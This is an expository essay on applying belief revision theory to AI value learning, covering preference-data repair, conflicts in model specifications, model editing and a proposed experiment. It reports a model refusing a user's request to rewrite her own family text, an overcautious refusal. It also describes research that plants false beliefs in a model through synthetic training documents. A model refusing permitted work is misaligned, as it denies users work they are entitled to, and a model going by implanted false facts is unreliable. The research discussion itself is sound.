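An unusual judgement may look wrong only because the annotator has information the model lacks. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) discuss someone who says her five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. A listener would probably ignore this, but might accept it after learning that the king had visited a local school.

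Many versions of credibility-limited revision assume that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible. If "the king visited the school and had lunch with my nephew" is credible, then "the king had lunch with my nephew" must be credible by itself, so these versions can't represent someone who would accept the first sentence but not the second. Booth and Varzinczak replace this assumption with a weaker one, that if two sentences are credible, so is the claim that at least one of them is true.

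AGM revision can rank all possible worlds by plausibility and pick the most plausible ones in which the input is true. Booth and Varzinczak instead use an interval order, which gives each world a lower and an upper rank, with smaller numbers being more plausible. To revise, the model finds the smallest upper rank among the worlds that fit the input, then keeps those of them whose lower rank is no larger. Booth and Varzinczak also use a more general ordering, a biorder, in which a world's upper rank can be smaller than its lower rank. Such a world is unstable and can leave the model with no world to keep.

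Two possibilities from one of their examples can stand for the annotator's judgement:

| Possibility | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| N, and new tests show that the patient will recover | 2 | 3 |
| N, and there are no new tests | 3 | 1 |

If N arrives without an explanation, both rows fit it. The smallest upper rank is 1, and both lower ranks are larger, so no possibility is left. The model sets N aside and does not change. If the annotator mentions the new tests, only the top row fits. Its lower rank of 2 is below its upper rank of 3, so the model accepts N. It can then keep P and give up F, which is out of date.

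Booth and Varzinczak prove that when the biorder is transitive, their method amounts to credibility-limited revision that applies AGM revision to the inputs it accepts. Under a weaker form of transitivity, it applies interval-order revision to those inputs instead. Interval-order revision can violate vacuity, so it may remove a commitment even when the input conflicts with nothing in the model.

The method suits feedback from experts, who often have reasons that a form has no field for. But a manipulative annotator can invent an explanation too, so the developers would need to check the test results before accepting it.

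### What one revision leaves open

Feedback keeps arriving, so developers have to revise a model many times. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain why the AGM postulates give little help with repeated revision. Each revision uses a plausibility ordering to determine the new beliefs. The next revision needs a new ordering, but the postulates don't determine it. Two models can therefore hold the same beliefs after one judgement and different beliefs after the next.

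In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates. Suppose a model receives an earlier judgement and then a later one:

| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| C1 | If the later judgement implies the earlier one, the model ends up with the same beliefs as if only the later one had arrived |
| C2 | The same is true if the later judgement contradicts the earlier one |
| C3 | If the later judgement alone would have led the model to accept the earlier one, the model accepts the earlier one after receiving both |
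| C4 | If the later judgement alone would not have led the model to reject the earlier one, the model doesn't reject it after receiving both |

A new judgement must not change the order among the worlds that fit it, or the order among those that don't. It also must not lower a world that fits it relative to one that doesn't.

C2 is the most disputed. Suppose a judge submits "A≻B and C≻D" as one statement, and someone else then says B≻A. This contradicts the statement as a whole, so C2 requires the model to proceed as if the judge had never submitted it. The model loses her preference for C over D, although nobody questioned it. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) treats such inputs as a set of separate sentences rather than one combined sentence, which can change the results of later revisions.

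The four postulates still permit very different methods. Suppose a model considers four rankings of the chatbot's answers possible, and a judge then says C≻A. The table lists the rankings from most to least plausible:

| Place | Before | Natural revision | Restrained revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A‑B‑C | C‑A‑B | C‑A‑B | C‑A‑B |
| 2 | C‑A‑B | A‑B‑C | A‑B‑C | B‑C‑A |
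| 3 | A‑C‑B and B‑C‑A, tied | A‑C‑B and B‑C‑A, tied | B‑C‑A | A‑B‑C |
| 4 | | | A‑C‑B | A‑C‑B |

Natural revision moves the most plausible ranking that fits the judgement to the top and changes nothing else. Lexicographic revision moves every ranking that fits the judgement above every ranking that doesn't, much as a strong command reorders options in dynamic preference logic. Restrained revision makes the same move as natural revision, but also uses the judgement to break ties between equally plausible rankings.

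All three methods now put C‑A‑B first, but the next judgement affects them differently. If it is B≻C, natural and restrained revision return to A‑B‑C and drop C≻A, while lexicographic revision keeps C≻A and puts B‑C‑A first. If the next judgement is instead that C belongs in the middle, restrained and lexicographic revision put B‑C‑A first. Natural revision leaves A‑C‑B and B‑C‑A tied, so the earlier judgement that C beats A has no effect on the result.

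Booth and Meyer reject natural revision for this reason. They repeat an example from Darwiche and Pearl, in which someone sees what looks like a bird, notices it is red and then learns from an expert that it isn't a bird. Natural revision requires her to stop believing it is red.

Lexicographic revision can give recent input too much weight. In another of their examples, a tourist sees a red creature in the distance, and a local man says that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, she sees that it is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes her doubt that it is red, because the man spoke after she saw it. Restrained revision keeps her observation. But if the creature had only seemed red and the man were a bird expert, lexicographic revision would give the more sensible result.

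Restrained revision can preserve old commitments too strongly. Suppose a value model includes the commitment that the chatbot should list a drug's side effects. Ten doctors then each say that the chatbot should give frequencies if it lists side effects, and that it should not give frequencies. Together, these two statements imply that it shouldn't list side effects. But neither statement alone contradicts the old commitment, so restrained revision keeps it no matter how many doctors make both statements. Booth and Meyer call this result clearly unreasonable when the statements come from different sources, and conclude that no single method suits every situation.

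*On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) suggests choosing the revision method based on where the new information comes from. Lexicographic revision suits sources whose information has held up through later changes, while natural revision suits information about a single case. A developer could also use natural revision for every new judgement at first, then switch to lexicographic revision if the judgement proves to apply more generally.

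### When the last comparison wins

In the three-answer example, revising by C≻A put answer C first only because that verdict arrived last. The table gives the result for each possible last verdict if the developers always accept the latest one, then keep the better supported of the other two:

| Last verdict | Kept | Rejected | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B | B≻C (60 judgements) | C≻A (55) | A, B, C |
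| B≻C | A≻B (80) | C≻A (55) | A, B, C |
| C≻A | A≻B (80) | B≻C (60) | C, A, B |

The three verdicts can arrive in six orders. Four of them give the patient answer A and two give her answer C.

Revising after each judgement would be worse. If the developers go through the 100 judgements on A and B in random order and always accept the latest, there is a 20% chance that the model ends up with B≻A, even though 80 of the judgements favour A. Kemeny's method and a Bradley–Terry fit to all the data avoid this problem because they ignore the order in which judgements arrive. Order can still matter when a neural network trains on one batch after another.

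Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that if the world isn't changing, there is no general reason to favour recent information. Someone who comes home to three messages about a party she missed shouldn't care which friend called last. Historians may trust older reports more, because the writers lived closer to the events. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) gives precedence to recent observations, but only as a convention that simplifies the presentation.

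Delgrande and colleagues instead assign a level of reliability to every item, old or new, and merge all the items, with more reliable ones taking precedence. Ordinary iterated revision is the special case in which each new item is more reliable than the last. All the postulates for iterated revision that they examine, except C2, follow from their postulates for merging.

The developers would still need to know how reliable each source is. Liberatore (2014) points out in *Belief revision by examples* that the first time someone merges the sources, this information has to come from outside. *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (Liberatore, 2016) shows that a developer can sometimes rule out an assumption about reliability by trying it. If she assumes one annotator is completely reliable but the merged result rejects some of that annotator's judgements, the assumption can't be right.

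### Early errors and late arrivals

Protecting a core can lock in an early mistake. Suppose the developers had put a rule in the core against ever mentioning a terminal diagnosis. Judgements that a credibility-limited model rejects leave it unchanged, so a thousand doctors who objected one after another would have no more effect than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called improvement, which makes a rejected sentence more plausible without accepting it. Repeated objections could then eventually change the model, but so could repeated messages from one manipulator. It would be safer to keep a record of rejected judgements, count the people who made them and have someone review the core when many independent people object.

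Favouring recent input makes manipulation easy. Under the rule in the last table, someone who wants the chatbot to give answer C only has to ensure that the verdict on C and A arrives last. Under Kemeny's method, she would need to add 11 votes for C over A.

But pooling all the data makes a model slow to follow a real change in people's values. If everyone came to prefer B to A tomorrow, the developers would need 61 new judgements, all for B, to outweigh the old 80 to 20 majority for A. Delgrande and colleagues' argument against favouring recent information doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the facts stay the same.

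Logicians distinguish revision, which corrects a description of an unchanged world, from update, which records that the world has changed. In the encyclopedia's example, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there was a book there all along, she can conclude there was no magazine. If she learns instead that somebody has since put a book there, there may be a magazine on the table too.

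A judge who ranks A above B and later ranks B above A may be correcting a mistake or reporting a new preference. If she is correcting a mistake, the developers should remove her old answer. If her preference has changed, they can keep both answers and record the dates, since preferring A in March doesn't contradict preferring B in November. The chatbot should then follow the November answer, unless she changed her mind under pressure that she would reject on reflection.

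## Applying revision rules to trained models

A revision rule works on a list of commitments, and a trained chatbot doesn't have one. Training spreads its values over billions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight holds the preference for one answer over another. Developers could apply the rules to the judgements they train the chatbot on, to the principles they write for it, or to the weights.

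No published work seems to have applied AGM-style rules to a reward model or to a chatbot's written principles. The nearest attempt is *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which repairs contradictions among a language model's answers to several questions about the same case. When a new answer conflicts with earlier ones, the language model tries changing or weakening the new answer before retracting any of the earlier ones. The method takes from belief revision the aim of changing as little as possible, but it protects old commitments against new ones, whereas AGM revision favors the new ones.

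### Repairing the judgements before training

The following procedure for preference data is an illustration that combines methods described earlier:

1. Record every judgement separately, with the prompt, the two answers, the judge, the date and any reason she gave.
2. For each prompt, find the majority verdicts that lie on a cycle, and leave all the others alone.
3. Ask the judges about those pairs again, and allow "no preference", to remove slips and forced choices.
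4. Rank the verdicts that still conflict by entrenchment.
5. Go through them from the most entrenched to the least, and keep each one unless it completes a cycle with those already kept. Refer ties to a person.
6. Retrain the reward model, and store the dropped verdicts in case new evidence supports them.

Step 5 avoids listing every cycle, and it drops nothing needlessly, because putting back any dropped verdict would complete a cycle.

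The ranking in step 4 has to record the number of judges as well as the size of each majority. A 60 to 40 majority among 100 judges is stronger evidence of a public preference than a unanimous verdict from three, because an evenly divided public would produce the first result only about 3% of the time and the second 12.5% of the time. The ranking should also record the judges' expertise, whether they compared the two answers directly, and which principle or reason supports the verdict. Developers should settle the ranking before they see which answer it favours.

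Retraining is harder than it looks. In the three-answer example, the procedure drops C≻A and ranks the answers A, B, C. A Bradley–Terry model has to learn that ranking from data, so the developers must decide what to do with the 100 judgements on C and A:

| Treatment of the judgements on C and A | Fitted ranking | Predicted share who prefer A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | A, C, B | 60% |
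| Replace them with an even split | A, C, B | 63% |
| Delete all 100 | A, B, C | 86% |
| Delete only the 55 for C | A, B, C | 91% |

45% of the judges preferred A to C. Both treatments that produce the intended ranking make the model much less accurate about this pair than ordinary fitting does. To keep 100 judgements on every pair, the developers would have to record at least 61 to 39 in favour of A before B overtook C, and the judges did not vote that way. Consolidation settles the order of the answers but not how strongly people prefer one to another, so the developers should keep the original vote shares for anyone who needs to know how divided people were.

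Consolidation also has no rule for answers that nobody has judged, whereas a reward model scores every answer it is given. Suppose C was the most reassuring of the three. Retraining without C≻A removes some evidence that people value reassurance, so the model may give lower scores to reassuring answers to quite different questions. One deletion in a large dataset would hardly matter, but developers who rank comparisons by number of judgements will repeatedly drop those on questions that few people were asked about. Together, these small deletions could change the model a lot. Developers can check for this by comparing the old and new scores on prompts where they removed nothing.

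### Contradictions in written principles

Many developers also write down how a model should behave, in a document called a constitution or model specification. Such a document is closer to a belief base than the weights are, and it can contain contradictions too.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested models with requests that force a choice between two values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three language models turn the pairs into requests. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and a language model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000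 requests produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

That figure counts disagreements between models, not contradictions within a specification. Companies follow different principles, so their models can disagree even if every specification is consistent. Zhang and colleagues' second test is more informative because it used five OpenAI models, which share a published specification. Three models, one of which was also among the five, judged whether the answers complied with it. The judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed sharply with one another. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

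Zhang and colleagues then read some of these cases and found direct contradictions, but they don't say how many. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid harm. When a request could serve either research or a dangerous purpose, a model would violate one principle by complying and the other by refusing.

Other cases depended on interpretation. One user wanted her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang, and the model refused. One judge approved of the refusal, citing a principle about the user's best interests, while another objected because the specification lets users transform their own text. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68–77% of answers, so some of the apparent violations are probably the judges' errors.

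*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) starts from the text of a specification, which it breaks into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required result and a level of authority. If higher levels override lower ones, the levels work like an entrenchment ordering. But 190 of the rules are at the highest level, and about a third of all possible pairs of rules share a level. The ordering can't settle a conflict between two rules at the same level.

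When a document leaves a conflict open, the model that applies it has to resolve the conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that an AI judge may then fall back on its own background preferences, so its verdicts no longer follow from the constitution alone. The verdict can also depend on how developers pose the question. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), a judge that reads all the rules at once can reach a different verdict from one that applies them separately, which might weaken rules that are supposed to be absolute. Stating how the rules interact reduces the difference.

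### What revising a list of rules would take

Suppose the medical chatbot's constitution contains the two principles from the earlier example, always telling patients the truth (T) and never causing them distress (D). These conflict only in situations where a true statement would distress a patient, so a program that checks the constitution has to search for such situations as well as compare the wording of the principles.

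Language models are unreliable at finding conflicts between rules. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two models looked for conflicts in a small set of coding rules, to which researchers had added an opposing rule for each original. Among the 11 pairs relevant to the models' tasks, one model found nine conflicts and the other found five. Both models also missed a less obvious conflict, between two rules with no shared vocabulary, in all five attempts. Because the rules were artificial, these figures are weak evidence of how many hidden conflicts a real constitution would contain.

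Once the developers find the conflict between T and D, they need to rank the principles. They could add a sentence saying that truth comes first, but priority rules can also conflict. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) experiments with constitutions in which researchers reverse one priority at a time. The shorter constitution has six principles and five priority rules, which connect the principles without forming a loop, so no reversal can make the ranking circular. A longer one has ten principles and twelve priority rules. If each rule concerns a different pair, the rules must form at least one loop, and reversing a single priority might put honesty above privacy, privacy above autonomy and autonomy above honesty.

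The developers should usually narrow D to exclude distress caused by the truth, rather than delete D. They also have to trace everything that depended on the old wording. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a working version of this process for labelling conversations. A person identifies a problem, an AI system redrafts the relevant section and checks it against the rest, and the person accepts or rejects the draft. The team then regenerates the prompts, labelling guidelines and tests from the new text. If the constitution shapes training, the developers would also have to retrain the model, since editing the document doesn't change the model's weights.

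### Training as belief change

Training itself can look like a series of revisions. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, proves this for networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1 and whose signals travel in one direction only. For each output, such a network is equivalent to a logical formula that is true of exactly those inputs for which the output is 1. When a training step changes some of the results, it replaces one formula with another. If Kᵢ is the belief set for the network before step i, then

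Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ ∗ φ) ÷ ψ

for some sentences φ and ψ. The revision is lexicographic, and both operations satisfy postulates of the kind that Darwiche and Pearl proposed for repeated change.

The proof assumes that the result for each input changes at most once during training. Aravanis acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed but reports that it held in two examples. In one, a network learned to detect whether at least two of its three inputs were 1, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over four stages. In the other, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and classified 29 of 30 training images correctly.

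The theorem describes training only after the fact, because φ and ψ are worked out by comparing the network before and after each step. A developer therefore can't use them to choose the next step. The theorem also doesn't show that training gives up the least entrenched commitments. The proof starts with an ordering that treats every possibility outside the first belief set as equally plausible, so the ordering contains no information about which commitments matter more. The formulas also soon become unmanageable. The second example used images with only 100 black or white pixels, which still allows about 10³⁰ different images. A reward model takes whole conversations as input and returns a score instead of 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

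Aravanis also cites a related result that may matter more for value learning. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showed that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can learn the truth whenever any method can, while a more conservative method that changes beliefs as little as possible sometimes can't learn it even when another method could. A rule that protects old commitments too strongly may therefore prevent a model from ever learning what people want.

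### When a reason disappears

A chatbot also has to revise its conclusions during a conversation, without any change to its weights. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether language models give up a conclusion only if nothing else supports it, as a belief base does. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws B's priority. B is still the right choice, but many models switched to someone else.

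They tested ten open-weight models on this task and three others, one about keeping track of changing situations (bAbI) and two about logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows average error rates:

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, when the answer should stay | The same, with written reasoning | After, when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 0% | 53% | 26% | 7% |
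| bAbI | 24% | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| FOLIO | 37% | 69% | 47% | 19% |
| ProofWriter | 47% | 71% | 59% | 58% |

The first task gives the clearest evidence, because every model got the original question right. On that task and on FOLIO, the models seem to have treated the withdrawal as a cue to change the answer. On ProofWriter they were wrong nearly half the time before the withdrawal, so it didn't cause some of the later errors.

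When the answer should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence reduced errors by only about three percentage points. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task reduced these errors by 32 to 53 points, but fine-tuning on the candidate task reduced errors on the other tasks by only two to six points. The models may have learned to do particular tasks rather than learned a general method of revision. None of them had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

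The same failure would matter for values. If a hospital tells its chatbot that one confidentiality rule no longer applies, the chatbot may start sharing information that a second rule still protects.

### Editing the weights directly

Model editing changes selected weights so that a language model gives a new answer to a particular question, such as the name of a singer's latest album. Developers usually also want the model to draw the right consequences, which makes editing a kind of belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve difficulties with this idea. Several apply to values as much as to facts:

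- The right consequences depend on what the model already accepts, and nobody has a full list of that.
- An edit usually arrives without a source or any context. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but to resist someone who is trying to remove its safety training.
- A language model learns from many authors and may imitate them all, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.
- Predicting the next word in a fixed body of text may never teach a model how to revise beliefs.
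- A model can express 80% confidence through the probability of its words or by saying "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on an artificial world in which, for example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They used a Bayesian calculation to determine the correct response to each edit. After an edit, the model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly. But it correctly answered only 1% of the related questions whose answers should also have changed. They say that a larger model might do better.

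Later studies of larger models found other weaknesses. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had originally got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, and had cut off its output before it could add mistakes. In the 2025 tests, success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row.

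Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to state that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then had them complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models tended to write "English" again. In tests of nine editing methods on one model and one set of facts, the edited model gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary questions, but also to 67–77% of negated ones. On another set, it did so for only 4–8% of negated questions. But when the researchers edited in negated statements from that set, the model still gave the denied answer to 34–56% of ordinary questions. An edit that links two words regardless of "not" would be dangerous for values, because "deceive patients" and "do not deceive patients" differ only in the words "do not".

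Training a model on synthetic documents is slower than editing its weights directly, but works much better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that all assumed the same false claim. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used the higher figure in related tasks and often defended such claims in debate. The method was less reliable when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

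Putting the information in the prompt takes fewer resources but has a weaker effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), special training made a model more likely to treat prompted facts as true, but it still abandoned them when a user argued back. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds a check that rejects risky edits before they are applied, much as credibility-limited revision rejects implausible input.

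These studies concern facts, and values may behave differently. Still, the most successful method changes the weights through the training data, where developers can see which commitments they are adding. For now, that makes the training data the most promising place to apply revision rules.

### An experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether principled revision of the data produces a better value model than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. The following design is a proposal. Researchers could write four answers to each of 200 questions that set qualities such as frankness and kindness against each other, and have 30 people compare all six pairs for each question. That takes 36,000 judgements. They would set aside 50 of the questions for testing, along with some of the judgements on the rest, and train reward models on five versions of the remaining data:

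| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All the judgements | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting |
| Consolidated, with verdicts ranked by number of judgements | Tests the simplest form of entrenchment |
| Consolidated, with verdicts ranked by the judges' own priorities | Tests whether people's reasons improve the result |
| One verdict removed at random from each remaining cycle until none is left | Shows whether consistency alone helps |
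| The same number of judgements removed at random from outside the cycles | Shows the effect of having less data |

Every version should use the same base model and the same amount of training, with several random starts. Before they see any results, the researchers should fix the entrenchment rankings and decide how to treat judgements on dropped pairs.

Bradley–Terry fitting makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible, so it has an advantage if researchers test how well each model predicts new judgements of the same kind. Consolidation tends to keep the larger majorities, so it has an advantage if they count the majorities that each model matches. Researchers should report both measures, but rely more on one that neither method optimises. Some weeks later, the judges could see all four answers side by side, together with any conflicts in the earlier verdicts, and rank the answers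 again. They should be free to declare ties, decline or keep a cycle, and they shouldn't know the output of either method. The better model would disagree with the judges' new ranking on the order of fewer pairs.

Simulated judges would provide a further check because researchers would know the judges' true values. Some judges should make random errors, some should share a bias, and some should hold different values. Bradley–Terry fitting ought to do well when errors follow the formula it assumes, so the simulations should also include other kinds of error. The researchers should also compare the models' scores on the 50 reserved questions to see whether removing a verdict changed preferences elsewhere.

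If consolidation does no better than removing verdicts at random, the entrenchment ranking adds nothing, even if both beat ordinary fitting. If only the version based on the judges' own priorities does better, the benefit comes from asking people for reasons. A small study could easily miss a real difference. If people side with consolidation in 55% of the cases where it disagrees with Bradley–Terry, the researchers would need about 780 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. A set of 200 questions can't provide that many, so they should first run a pilot to find out how often the two methods disagree.
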